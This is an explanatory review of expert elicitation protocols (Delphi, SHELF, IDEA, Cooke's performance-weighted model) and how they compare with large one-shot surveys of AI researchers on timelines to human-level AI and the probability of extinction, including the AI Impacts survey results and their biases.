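# Expert elicitation about the future of AI: interactive, focused and near-term methods compared with surveys of researchers

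## What expert elicitation is and how it differs from a survey

Expert elicitation means collecting judgments, often as probabilities, from knowledgeable people using a documented procedure. Scientists and regulators use it when there is too little data to settle a question, such as how far melting ice sheets will raise the sea. Since the early 1970s, researchers have also asked experts about the future of artificial intelligence (AI), especially when machines will be able to do most of the work that people do. The best-known answers come from large surveys, in which AI researchers fill in a questionnaire once, on their own. In other studies, experts share their reasoning with each other, focus on one narrow subject, or forecast events that are near enough to check. These studies usually require more effort from each expert, which may not produce better judgments.

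The usual argument for asking experts is that some decisions have to be made before the research can be done. The engineer Granger Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, defends elicitation in such cases but warns against treating it as a cheap replacement for research. The problem is worse for new risks such as human-level AI, which has no past cases to count the way an insurer counts house fires. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* (Knol, Slottje and colleagues, 2010) describes the result as a temporary summary of limited knowledge that policy can rest on until better evidence arrives.

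Expert elicitation assumes that somebody has knowledge worth eliciting. Morgan points out that people can know a great deal about a topic and still have little basis for predicting it. Their ability to predict is more doubtful when the outcome depends more on human behavior than on natural processes that have well-tested models. AI is a difficult case because its progress depends partly on engineering, which specialists understand, and partly on investment, law and the choices of a few companies.

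### Probabilities, medians and quantiles

In an elicitation, a probability expresses how strongly a person believes something, given what they know. It need not come from counting past cases, but it must obey the laws of probability. Organizers ask for numbers because people can mean very different probabilities by the same word. Morgan reports that when members of a committee advising the US Environmental Protection Agency attached numbers to verbal terms, the lowest probability they would call "likely" differed among them by a factor of about ten thousand.

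Morgan's teaching example is a colleague's drive to the airport in normal midday traffic. When asked for the longest it could take, the colleague says 45 minutes. He then remembers a 60-minute trip that ended in a missed flight and raises the maximum to 65. He puts the minimum between 25 and 30 minutes. He gives a probability of 0.98 that the drive will take less than 60 minutes, and 0.65 that it will take more than 40.

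Each of those last two answers gives a quantile, the value below which a given share of the probability lies. If the chance of exceeding 40 minutes is 0.65, the chance of staying below it is 0.35, so 40 minutes is the colleague's 0.35 quantile, and 60 minutes is his 0.98 quantile. The median, or 0.5 quantile, is the time that the drive is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. It must lie between 40 and 60 minutes, and a few more questions would narrow that range. The interviewer asks for a best estimate last because people who start from a figure tend to adjust it too little.

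Studies of AI often use "median" in two senses at once, for the midpoint of one person's forecast and for the middle answer in a group. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report a survey from 2012 and 2013 about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They asked each respondent for the year by which it would exist with 50 percent probability, which is that respondent's own median. The middle one of these years was 2040. The published figure is therefore a median of medians, and it does not mean that each expert, or the field as a whole, saw an even chance by 2040. The mean of the same answers was 2081, because a few people named very distant years (the form went up to the year 5000) and nobody could offset them by naming a year in the past. The averages exclude seven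 people who ticked "never".

### One questionnaire, or a structured procedure

Müller and Bostrom ran a one-shot survey, a questionnaire that each expert answers once without seeing anyone else's answers. Under the broad definition above, this is a minimal form of elicitation. Structured elicitation adds fixed steps for choosing experts, asking questions, giving feedback, revising answers and combining them.

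The two approaches differ in who answers. A survey aims to sample a population, so the response rate matters. Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people from four groups and received 170 responses. The response rate was 65 percent among people at two conferences on general-purpose AI but only 10 percent among members of a Greek professional association. Respondents from the two conference groups gave average probabilities of 18 and 24 percent that high-level machine intelligence would prove "extremely bad" for humanity in the long run, while the Greek association and a group of highly cited AI authors gave 6 and 8 percent, respectively. Because the conference groups supplied 115 of the 170 responses, the overall average of 18 percent mostly reflects their answers.

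Organizers of a structured elicitation deliberately choose a small panel that covers the range of responsible opinion, so they include minority schools of thought however few researchers belong to them. Knol and colleagues report that practitioners recommend at least six experts and see little benefit in having more than twelve. The organizers of one panel on ultrafine air particles and health asked researchers who had published at least two papers on the subject to nominate colleagues, then invited those with the most nominations. This method helps prevent organizers from simply choosing their friends, but it doesn't make the panel's average an estimate of what the field believes. With so few members, one unusual appointment can shift that average.

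Elicitation also takes more time with each expert than a survey does. Müller and Bostrom limited their form to four questions about AI and three about the respondent, on a single web page, so that more people would finish it. The organizers of the ultrafine-particle panel had a budget of about 20,000 euros for a two-day session with twelve experts, not counting time spent on preparation or analysis. A long conversation allows answers to be challenged. Morgan often brings a junior researcher who has just reviewed the literature and can object when an answer conflicts with published results. Sometimes the expert had forgotten the work and revises the answer, but more often the expert knows it and usefully explains why it deserves little weight.

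Survey respondents don't see one another's answers, but experts in an elicitation sometimes do. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously in rounds, seeing the group's answers and reasons before they answer again. A workshop allows open discussion. Many careful elicitations, however, consist of separate interviews in which no expert learns what another said.

Structured elicitation puts much more emphasis on experts' reasons than surveys do. Knol and colleagues strongly recommend collecting a rationale, the written reasons behind each judgment, because it can expose errors in thinking and helps readers understand outlying answers. Avin (2024) observes in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* that a survey shows what people think but not why, and so works best as a record of current belief. Müller and Bostrom tried to learn more from a questionnaire by having respondents choose the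 research approaches most likely to contribute to high-level machine intelligence, partly to see whether those choices went with earlier or later predicted dates. They found no relevant correlation, which left the spread in dates unexplained.

The last difference is in how the answers are combined. Survey researchers normally report a median or mean across respondents. Organizers of an elicitation may use a pooling formula, which merges several people's probabilities into one, or may ask the panel to talk until it can agree on a joint judgment. Morgan generally prefers to show the individual answers side by side instead, especially when experts have different models of what causes what.

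### Three separate choices of design

Studies that ask experts about AI's future differ in whether the experts interact, how narrow the subject is, and how far ahead the questions reach. In an interactive study, experts see or hear one another's answers and reasons and can revise their own. A focused study covers one narrow subject, such as AI R&D automation, which means using AI to do work that improves AI systems. A near-term question is about an observable event or quantity, and its answer will be known within about five years.

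Discussion among experts can reduce misunderstandings, but it can also distort their judgments. The organizers of a study on genetically modified crops interviewed experts one at a time because they had no money for a group meeting. They later suspected that some experts had understood the questions differently, and Knol and colleagues think a workshop might have reduced the problem. But *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019) describes how junior experts defer to senior ones, forceful speakers dominate, and groups seeking consensus become overconfident. Asking experts separately avoids those pressures but gives up the debate among them.

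A narrow focus lets organizers write precise questions and choose experts who know the subject. It can also produce a partial view, and for AI there may be hardly any suitable specialists. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) complained that few people know both a risk domain and AI development. Several were interested in whether language models could stand in for human experts, but others objected that the idea was new and had not been validated empirically.

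When questions concern the near future, researchers can check the answers and measure calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* notes that many elicitation projects have the advantage of concrete questions that will be resolved soon, which is mostly not true of questions about AI safety. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, caution that good calibration on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy about unprecedented events.

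These choices can be made separately. A survey whose respondents work alone can ask about next year, and an interactive tournament can ask about 2100, as the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, interviewed 24 people to develop "conditional trees", sets of questions about events that bear on a larger risk from AI. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) questions experts in repeated waves. *Introducing LEAP* explains that common free-text answers from one wave can become forecasting questions in the next, so ideas pass between experts who never confer. The table also includes the 2023 survey of AI authors and an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagreed about AI risk worked together to find out why.

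| Study | Date | Contact between experts | Subject | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's survey | 2012–2013 | Solitary | Broad | Long-term |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 2022 | Interactive | Broad | Mostly long-term |
| Conditional-trees interviews | 2022–2023 | Mostly solitary | Focused | Mixed |
| Survey of AI authors | 2023 | Solitary | Broad | Mostly long-term |
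| Adversarial collaboration on AI risk | 2023 | Interactive | Focused | Mixed |
| LEAP | 2025 onward | Mostly solitary | Broad | Mixed |

If a focused, interactive study with near-term questions gives different results from a broad survey, we can't tell why from the comparison alone. The discussion may have changed minds, the narrower questions may have had different answers all along, or the organizers may have invited different people.

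### Where the methods came from

The RAND Corporation, a US research organization with close ties to the military, developed the Delphi method in the late 1950s. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, described a series of questionnaires with "controlled opinion feedback" between rounds, designed to reach the most reliable consensus of a group. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, applied it to long-term trends in science and technology, including automation. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reported that answers usually drew closer together from round to round. But people can converge on a wrong answer, and RAND itself published Sackman's (1974) *Delphi Assessment*, which called the conventional technique unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. Later protocols weighted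 experts by performance and treated uncertainty more explicitly. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists nuclear regulation among the high-stakes fields where structured protocols became standard, citing 1990 work by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

Psychologists built a different tradition around forecasting tournaments. Resources' *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment* contrasts the engineers' panels of about ten chosen specialists with Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which drew on more than 3,000 forecasters of newsworthy events. The project selected the top 2 percent as the first "superforecasters", generalists with a record of very accurate forecasts.

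Most polls about human-level AI took the simpler one-shot form. The earliest that Müller and Bostrom list is Donald Michie's 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, whose most common estimate was that adult human-level intelligence was more than 50 years away. At a Dartmouth College conference in 2006, 100 of 123 voters thought that machines would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it. In 2009, 21 attendees of a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human breadth of ability, saw an even chance that a machine would pass the Turing test, by passing for a human in conversation, by 2040. The polls used different questions and had different audiences, and people who attend an AGI conference have usually already decided that AGI is worth pursuing.

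Role-play and scenario exercises are related to elicitation but produce stories instead of estimates. Helmer's early work included "operational games" in which experts acted as decision-makers. He argued, as quoted in the Institute for the Future's *Our Future History*, that an intelligent opponent forces a specialist to consider matters outside the specialty. Sarma and colleagues report that in AI wargames held in 2024, participants' policy advice varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had. Such exercises can uncover a hidden assumption or an unexpected move by a rival, but they don't produce a probability that can be scored once the outcome is known.

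## How the standard elicitation protocols work

Organizers who want more than a questionnaire can follow a published protocol. In 2014 the European Food Safety Authority recommended three to its risk assessors: a version of Delphi adapted for probabilities, the Sheffield elicitation framework (SHELF), and Roger Cooke's classical model. Researchers at the University of Melbourne and elsewhere developed a fourth, IDEA, from parts of the others. In all four, experts first write their answers privately. Delphi panelists then receive a summary of the group's answers and answer again. A SHELF group meets and settles on one probability distribution, while IDEA participants talk and then answer alone a second time. In Cooke's model, experts keep their first answers, and the organizers weight each expert by their performance on test questions with known answers.

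### Delphi

In a Delphi study, only the organizers know who wrote which answers and reasons. After each round, they send the panel a summary, typically the median answer, the spread, and the arguments for high and low values. This continues for a set number of rounds or until the answers stop changing. If the answers still differ, the organizers combine them, often with a simple average.

Early Delphi panels gave single best estimates. In the food authority's version, members also express their uncertainty by giving a plausible range, a median, and the lower and upper quartiles. People find this hard to learn from written instructions. When the authority first tried the method, it emailed detailed guidance to its experts. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, by the statistician Anthony O'Hagan, reports that their answers showed they had either not read it or not understood it. Delphi experts generally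 don't meet, so nobody could correct them on the spot. O'Hagan hopes that an online course taken beforehand will help.

Anonymity lets panelists change their minds without embarrassment, but it doesn't remove the pressure to conform. A panelist who learns only that most of the others chose a lower number may lower their own for that reason alone.

In a 1999 review of the experimental evidence on Delphi, Gene Rowe and George Wright counted twelve studies in which Delphi groups were more accurate than the average of people who had answered alone, two in which they were less accurate, and two ties. Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties. This is a good record, but the counts don't show how large the gains were, and many of the subjects were students. Hanea, McBride and colleagues conclude in *The Value of Performance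 Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that accuracy can improve over successive rounds but often doesn't, even when the answers converge. Improvement seems to depend on panelists seeing each other's reasoning as well as their numbers.

### SHELF

A SHELF workshop brings together about four to eight experts and a facilitator, who manages the discussion and knows how to elicit probabilities. O'Hagan describes one that he ran in July 2014 for a UK Department of Health project. The five experts included an epidemiologist, a statistician and a director of public health. They judged how the rate of long-term physical conditions, such as diabetes and heart disease, would change by 2035 among people aged 85 and over. The department wanted to know the number of conditions, which also depends on the current rate and the future population. Good data existed for both, so the experts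 judged only the percentage change in the rate.

The experts spent the morning on training, a practice question and a dossier of the evidence. In the afternoon each expert privately wrote down the lowest and highest plausible values. O'Hagan's test for these limits is to imagine a report that the true value lies just outside them. If the expert would believe the report, the range is too narrow. The experts then gave their median, followed by their quartiles, which together divide the range into four parts that the expert considers equally likely.

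This order limits the influence of early figures on later judgments. O'Hagan demonstrated that influence with about 180 people on his training courses, who gave probabilities that the number of Muslims in England and Wales exceeded 2 million and that it exceeded 8 million. Those who got the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities, on average, to both. In SHELF's private round, the experts supply all the numbers themselves.

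The facilitator then reveals the individual answers, and the experts explain their differences. They agree on what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing the whole discussion, though their own beliefs may still differ. The facilitator picks three values of the quantity, and the group decides what probability this observer would give to the true value being above or below each one. Using a different format from the individual answers discourages the experts from haggling over a compromise between their medians. Software then fits a curve to the three probabilities. The health group rejected the first curve because it was symmetric, then accepted a skewed one that ruled out any fall of more than 2 percent.

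Conformity is a risk because rank and personality can shape a consensus. SHELF organizers try to avoid inviting anyone who would naturally defer to another member. The facilitator also compares the final distribution with the members' private answers. If the group has become more certain than its members were, and nothing in the discussion justifies the change, conformity may be the cause.

In the health workshop, the group gave a probability of 0.2 to a rise of more than 4 percent, although only one expert had privately put it below 0.25. O'Hagan says he questioned the figure and the experts had reasons for keeping it, but the exchange isn't in the written record, so a reader can't tell whether the group was persuaded or just went along.

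O'Hagan argues that SHELF at least produces a distribution that some reasonable person could hold, whereas a mathematical average of several experts' distributions represents nobody's beliefs. In his experience, groups have always agreed on the observer's view. That is encouraging, but groups might also agree because they want to finish a long meeting.

There is very little evidence on SHELF's accuracy. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) used a clinical trial to compare SHELF with equal weights and with Cooke's model. The SHELF group's judgment was better than any member's initial judgment, but the group had only three members. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, believe this was the first study to validate SHELF's performance.

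### IDEA

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Participants first research the question and answer it alone. If the question is about a single event, each person gives the lowest plausible probability, then the highest, then a best estimate. Participants then see everyone's answers and discuss them in person, by email or on a website. A facilitator encourages them to compare evidence and clear up different readings of the question. Each person then makes a second, anonymous estimate, and the organizers combine these mathematically, with equal or unequal weights.

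This is a compromise between Delphi and SHELF. Participants can question each other directly, which Delphi panelists can't, and nobody has to endorse a group answer. Participants may learn who holds which view from the discussion, but someone who went along with a senior colleague can still write down a different number afterward.

The Melbourne team refined the protocol in the forecasting tournament that the Good Judgment Project won, which a US intelligence research agency began in 2011. Questions usually resolved within a year. One was whether Turkey would release the imprisoned Kurdish leader Abdullah Ocalan before April 2013. Over four years, 150 people answered at least one of 155 questions in both rounds, typically in groups of about ten. They ranged from self-taught enthusiasts to intelligence analysts, so the tournament was more a test of the procedure than of experts.

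Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the protocol remotely on questions in natural resource management. Pooled judgments almost always outperformed individual ones, and both improved in the second round. Other IDEA data suggest that participants stay close to their first answers unless they hear a good reason to move, which gives some reassurance that they aren't just conforming to the group. But comparing people's judgments before and after a discussion doesn't show how much the discussion itself helped, because they also had more time to think.

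Critics object that discussion makes experts' errors more alike, so averaging cancels fewer of them. IDEA's developers think the gain in understanding outweighs this drawback, and the second-round results are consistent with that. The lowest and highest probabilities are hard to interpret, because a range around a probability has no clear meaning for an event that happens once or not at all. Hanea and colleagues recommend using only the best estimate in the analysis, but still asking for the range because it may prompt people to consider how they could be wrong. They call this supposed benefit sensible but insufficiently tested.

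### Cooke's classical model

Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who are good at judging uncertainty. To show how well they do this, the experts answer test questions, also called seed or calibration questions, alongside the study's main questions. Both kinds of question come from the same field and have the same format. The organizers know the test answers or will soon learn them, but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert normally gives the 5, 50 and 95 percent quantiles.

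These three numbers divide the possible values into four intervals. If the expert judges uncertainty well, the true value should fall below the 5 percent quantile 5 percent of the time, in each of the two middle intervals 45 percent of the time, and above the 95 percent quantile 5 percent of the time. Call these expected shares p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). After M test questions, let s₁ to s₄ be the shares of true values that actually fell in each interval. The gap between the two sets of shares is their relative information:

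I(s, p) = Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

This is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance:

C = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2M · I(s, p))

Here χ²₃ is a variable that follows the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is a standard distribution for testing whether counts match expectations. A score near 1 means a close match, while a score near 0 means that luck is a poor explanation for the mismatch.

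With 20 test questions, a perfectly calibrated expert would have 1, 9, 9 and 1 true values in the four intervals. Suppose an expert has 5 in each.

| Interval | Expected | Observed | sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% quantile | 1 | 5 | 0.402 |
| 5% to 50% | 9 | 5 | −0.147 |
| 50% to 95% | 9 | 5 | −0.147 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 1 | 5 | 0.402 |

The last column adds up to about 0.51. Multiplying this by 2 × 20 gives a test statistic of about 20.4, and the calibration score is about 0.00014. This expert's ranges were much too narrow, because they missed 10 of the 20 true values when they should have missed 2.

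Calibration isn't enough, because an expert can do well with ranges so wide that they are useless. The information score rewards a distribution that is concentrated instead of spread evenly over the possible values. For each question, the organizers take the span from the lowest to the highest value that any expert gave, include the true value if they know it, and usually add 10 percent at each end. If rₖ is the fraction of this span that lies in the expert's interval k, the score for the question is:

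K = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ)

The expert's overall information score is the average of their scores on the individual questions. Each score depends on how the expert spreads probability within the range, as well as on the range's width. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) gives examples on a scale from 0 to 100. Quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.14, and the wider set of 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55. Quantiles of 15, 17 and 75 are wider still but score 1.15, because the expert puts almost half the probability between 15 and 17.

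An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, provided that the calibration score reaches a cutoff α:

wᵢ = CᵢKᵢ / Σⱼ CⱼKⱼ, with wᵢ = 0 if Cᵢ < α

The sum includes only the experts who reach the cutoff, α. The organizers usually choose the α that gives the pooled forecast the best combined score on the test questions, then take the weighted average of the experts' distributions. A fictional exercise from TU Delft, the Dutch university where Cooke's method was developed, shows how the scores affect the weights. Expert A has the highest information score, 1.418, but gets almost no weight because the calibration score is only 0.000036. Expert B scores 0.608 for calibration and 0.558 for information, and gets a weight of 0.43. Expert C scores 0.327 for calibration and 1.354 for information, and gets a larger weight, 0.57, because the much higher information score more than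 makes up for the lower calibration score.

Small differences in calibration scores mean little. With ten test questions, the highest possible score is 0.83, because ten true values can't be divided in exactly the ideal proportions. Hanea and Nane describe two imaginary experts whose answers differ only in four medians. One scores 0.83 and the other 0.39, because the second expert's four medians exactly equal the true values, and the formula counts each of those values as falling in the interval below the median. Very low scores are more informative, and they are common. In studies from before 2006, 73 percent of 322 experts scored below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis. Only 6.7 percent of the pooled forecasts that Hanea and Nane examined, which included equally weighted ones, scored that low. Most of the improvement in calibration seems to come from combining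 experts' forecasts, however they are weighted.

O'Hagan doubts that people can judge 5 and 95 percent quantiles. He asked people on a course how long a taxi ride to Heathrow Airport would take. Some first gave a time they were 95 percent sure of not exceeding, and others a time they were "almost sure" of not exceeding. Both groups answered about 90 minutes on average. SHELF relies on medians and quartiles for this reason. A defender of Cooke's model can reply that its test questions reveal which experts set their outer quantiles too close together, although that doesn't help when all of them do.

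The cutoff also makes some organizers uneasy, because it can leave most of a panel with no weight. In a study of ice sheets, the best-scoring combination used only two experts. Hanea and Nane answer that experts with no weight still help to set the range of possible values, and that their knowledge usually overlaps with that of the weighted experts. This is a reasonable statistical answer, but it may not satisfy someone who wanted the panel to represent several schools of thought.

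### Whether performance weights beat equal weights

Performance weights require test questions, which equal weights don't, so they are worth the extra work only if they produce better forecasts. Comparing the two methods on the questions used to set the weights would favor performance weights, which are already fitted to those answers. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, therefore tested them on separate questions. They used 33 commissioned studies from 2006 to early 2015, with panels of 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 test questions each. For each study, they calculated weights from about 80 percent of the test questions and scored the pooled forecast on the rest. They repeated this for every possible split, which meant 45 splits for a study with ten test questions.

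Performance weights had the better combined score in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result at least this lopsided would be about 0.001. Performance weights typically scored about 1.4 times as high as equal weights, compared with 3.4 times when the same questions were used to set and test the weights. The ratio was more than 7 in one study and less than 0.5 in another.

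On the held-back questions, performance weights had a calibration score about 75 percent as high as that of equal weights, but a higher combined score because their distributions were about twice as informative. Colson and Cooke consider the loss of calibration small, since calibration scores within a single panel often differ by factors of thousands. Someone who mainly fears an unforeseen extreme outcome might still prefer the wider, equally weighted forecast.

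Earlier tests had given mixed results. The decision analyst Robert Clemen removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights, and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but none in a later analysis of 40.

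Cooke objects that removing single questions is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin a 0.8 probability of heads and another gives it 0.2. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and the pooled probability of heads is 0.5. If one tail is removed and has to be predicted from the remaining tosses, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second. The pooled probability of heads rises to 0.68, and that of tails falls to 0.32. Removing any question shifts weight toward the experts who did badly on it. The objection is sound, and holding back 20 percent of the questions reduces the problem without eliminating it.

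One reservation is that Cooke helped to run the most favorable large test, which measures performance by his own model's combined score. An independent team led by Justin Eggstaff, working mostly with older studies, partly addressed this. In 74 percent of its out-of-sample predictions, the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one. A second reservation, which O'Hagan notes, is that all these tests use some test questions to predict others. They don't show how well the weights work on the questions the experts were hired to answer, because the answers to those rarely become known.

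Hanea and colleagues wrote in a 2021 review that they knew of no experiment large enough to show whether SHELF, IDEA or Cooke's model works best. Organizers therefore have to choose partly on other grounds, such as whether the experts can meet and whether good test questions exist.

### Finding test questions about AI

Performance weighting assumes that experts who do well on the test questions will also do well on the real ones. Hanea and Nane therefore consider the best test questions to be predictions from the same field that will resolve shortly after the elicitation. Suppose a panel meets in November 2019 to forecast the share of European children who will be unvaccinated in 2030. It could be tested on the shares for 2015 to 2018, if the only source for these is an official report due that December. Past facts from the same field, or predictions from a neighboring one, are acceptable.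 Past facts from a neighboring field are a last resort. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 test questions for a full-day workshop.

Organizers can't test a panel on past arrivals of human-level AI, because there haven't been any. They could ask about past results on AI benchmarks, but specialists may remember them, and the questions would then test memory rather than how well someone judges uncertainty. Confidential results from AI companies could work if the companies shared them. In practice, organizers mostly use near-term questions, such as how a future model will score on a given benchmark or how much computing power a company will have next year. They then have to wait for the answers before they can calculate any weights.

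The answers to near-term questions about AI also tend to share a common cause. The calibration formula treats the test questions as independent, but a year of unexpectedly fast progress could push many answers up together. Suppose an expert underestimates the pace, so that all 20 true values land above the expert's medians, 18 of them below the 95 percent quantile and 2 above it. Only 2 of the 20 values fall outside the outer quantiles, which is the expected number. Yet the calibration score is about 0.000004, lower than that of the overconfident expert in the worked example, because the formula counts one mistake about the year as 20 separate mistakes. Someone who happened to guess the pace correctly would likewise look highly skilled. Test questions about different parts of the field, resolving in different years, would reduce the problem but take longer to collect.

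Another difficulty is that test questions should have the same form as the real ones. Organizers have used Cooke's model almost entirely for quantities, but many important questions about AI concern events that may never happen, such as an AI takeover. Cooke proposed a version for probabilities of events, but it needs many more test questions and has rarely been used.

Sarma and colleagues caution against assuming that experts who are well calibrated on short-term questions will be well calibrated on unprecedented events, and even a well-designed test would not resolve this concern. Hanea and colleagues note that researchers don't yet know how well experts' skill carries over even to neighboring subjects. Delphi, SHELF and IDEA with equal weights don't need test questions, so organizers can apply them directly to distant outcomes, but this leaves the experts' calibration unmeasured.

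## The large survey of AI researchers

The best-known one-shot survey is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the 2023 edition, which had 2,778 respondents, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. AI Impacts has since released the 2024 results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". But people still mostly quote the 2023 figures, and in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues gave them as the latest large-scale expert estimate.

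### Who answered

AI Impacts chose five leading AI conferences and one leading journal, and tried to write to everyone who had published in any of them in the previous year. It found contact details for about 20,000 people, and 15 percent of those it contacted took the survey.

The respondents know how AI systems work, but few have studied where the technology is heading. Half had spent five years or less in their area of AI, and only 7.6 percent had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Grace and colleagues call them experts in AI research but not in forecasting, and warn against treating their predictions as a reliable guide to the truth.

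Many invitations went unanswered, so the survey may suffer from participation bias, which arises when people who answer a survey hold different opinions from people who don't. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who aren't concerned about AI may never have opened the questionnaire. AI Impacts has links to the AI safety community, which makes this objection somewhat more plausible.

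The organizers had tried to prevent this. They offered payment, sent many reminders, and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, about 15 percent of the people who looked at the opening pages left without answering anything. The survey was finished by 95 percent of those who answered at least one question, so very few quit when they reached the questions about extinction.

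A more telling check is to look only at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, since they are unlikely to have taken part out of concern about AI. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5 percent, the same as for the whole group, so worried researchers can't be the source of that figure.

The check is less informative about researchers who refuse to take part because they find the subject silly. Grace suggests, from what she calls a tiny informal poll, that they might make up about a tenth of non-respondents. Among respondents, 58 percent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. If every refuser would have answered zero and the other non-respondents resemble the respondents, about 53 percent of the people invited would give at least 5 percent, and the median would stay at 5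 percent. It would drop below that if refusers made up more than about 16 percent of non-respondents. The margin is narrow, though it assumes that every refuser would have answered zero.

Response rates also varied between groups. Women took part at about two-thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited, which limits the effect on the results. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to respond. They expected human-level AI sooner and gave higher probabilities of extinction, so their lower response rate makes the survey's forecast dates slightly too late and its extinction probabilities slightly too low.

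The organizers of a public event at Harvard University asked their audience nearly the same extinction question, and the median answer was between 40 and 60 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists the audience's self-selection among the likely reasons for the difference from the survey, along with small changes in the question and more than two years of AI progress since the survey.

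### How thousands of answers become one date

AI Impacts had too many questions for one person to answer in 15 minutes, so it sent most of them to only a random fraction of the respondents. For example, each person estimated when AI would be able to do each of four tasks from a list of 39, which produced around 250 estimates per task. AI Impacts also worded some questions in several ways and gave each wording to a different random group, so a large difference between the groups' answers almost certainly comes from the wording.

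For each event, a respondent gives three pairs of a probability and a date, such as 10 percent by 2030, 50 percent by 2045 and 90 percent by 2080. The analysts fit a gamma distribution to these points. This is a standard curve for waiting times, which starts at zero today and climbs toward certainty. One parameter sets its shape and another sets how far it stretches into the future. The analysts then average the curves:

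F̄(t) = (1/n) Σ Fᵢ(t)

Here Fᵢ(t) is the probability, on respondent i's curve, that the event happens within t years, and n is the number of respondents. The published date for a 50 percent chance is when the average, F̄(t), reaches 0.5.

Averaging respondents' curves can give a very different result from the median of medians that Müller and Bostrom reported. For example, one respondent might see an even chance of the event within 10 years and another within 100. If both curves have the simplest gamma shape, in which the yearly chance of the event stays constant until it happens, the first reaches about 84 percent after 26 years and the second about 16 percent, so the average is 50 percent. Neither respondent would name that date, which is a reason for caution when people's answers rest on rival models of AI progress.

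Curve fitting adds assumptions. A gamma curve always reaches certainty eventually, so it can't represent a belief that the event may never happen. It also adds dates that respondents didn't give. If someone answers 5, 10 and 20 percent for the next 10, 20 and 50 years, the fitted curve still produces a date when the chance reaches 50 percent. AI Impacts (2024) published a separate report by Tom Adamczewski on how to analyze such forecasts.

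### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That is a much stricter standard than Müller and Bostrom's, so the dates from the two surveys aren't comparable. Other respondents estimated when "full automation of labor" would arrive, meaning that machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both groups were told to think about feasibility, not adoption.

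| Edition | Respondents | 50% chance: every task | 50% chance: every occupation | Median probability of extremely bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |

In 2023 the average curve reached a 10 percent chance in 2027 for tasks and in 2037 for occupations.

The two 50 percent dates are hard to reconcile. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so if machines can beat people at every task a surgeon performs, they can do the surgeon's job. The last occupation should therefore become automatable at about the same time as the last task. In 2023 the dates were 69 years apart, and the gap exceeded 60 years in the other two editions as well. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called the results "full of contradictions".

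The organizers say they don't know the reason for the 69-year gap. In an earlier preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) discuss several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That could make the other date later, but it would explain most of the gap only if respondents thought a long breakdown of science was quite likely.

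The order of the questions is a more plausible explanation. Before estimating when full automation would arrive, respondents estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated, most often one in computing and mathematics or in the sciences. Someone who has just thought about the job hardest to automate will probably choose a later date than someone thinking about "every task" in the abstract.

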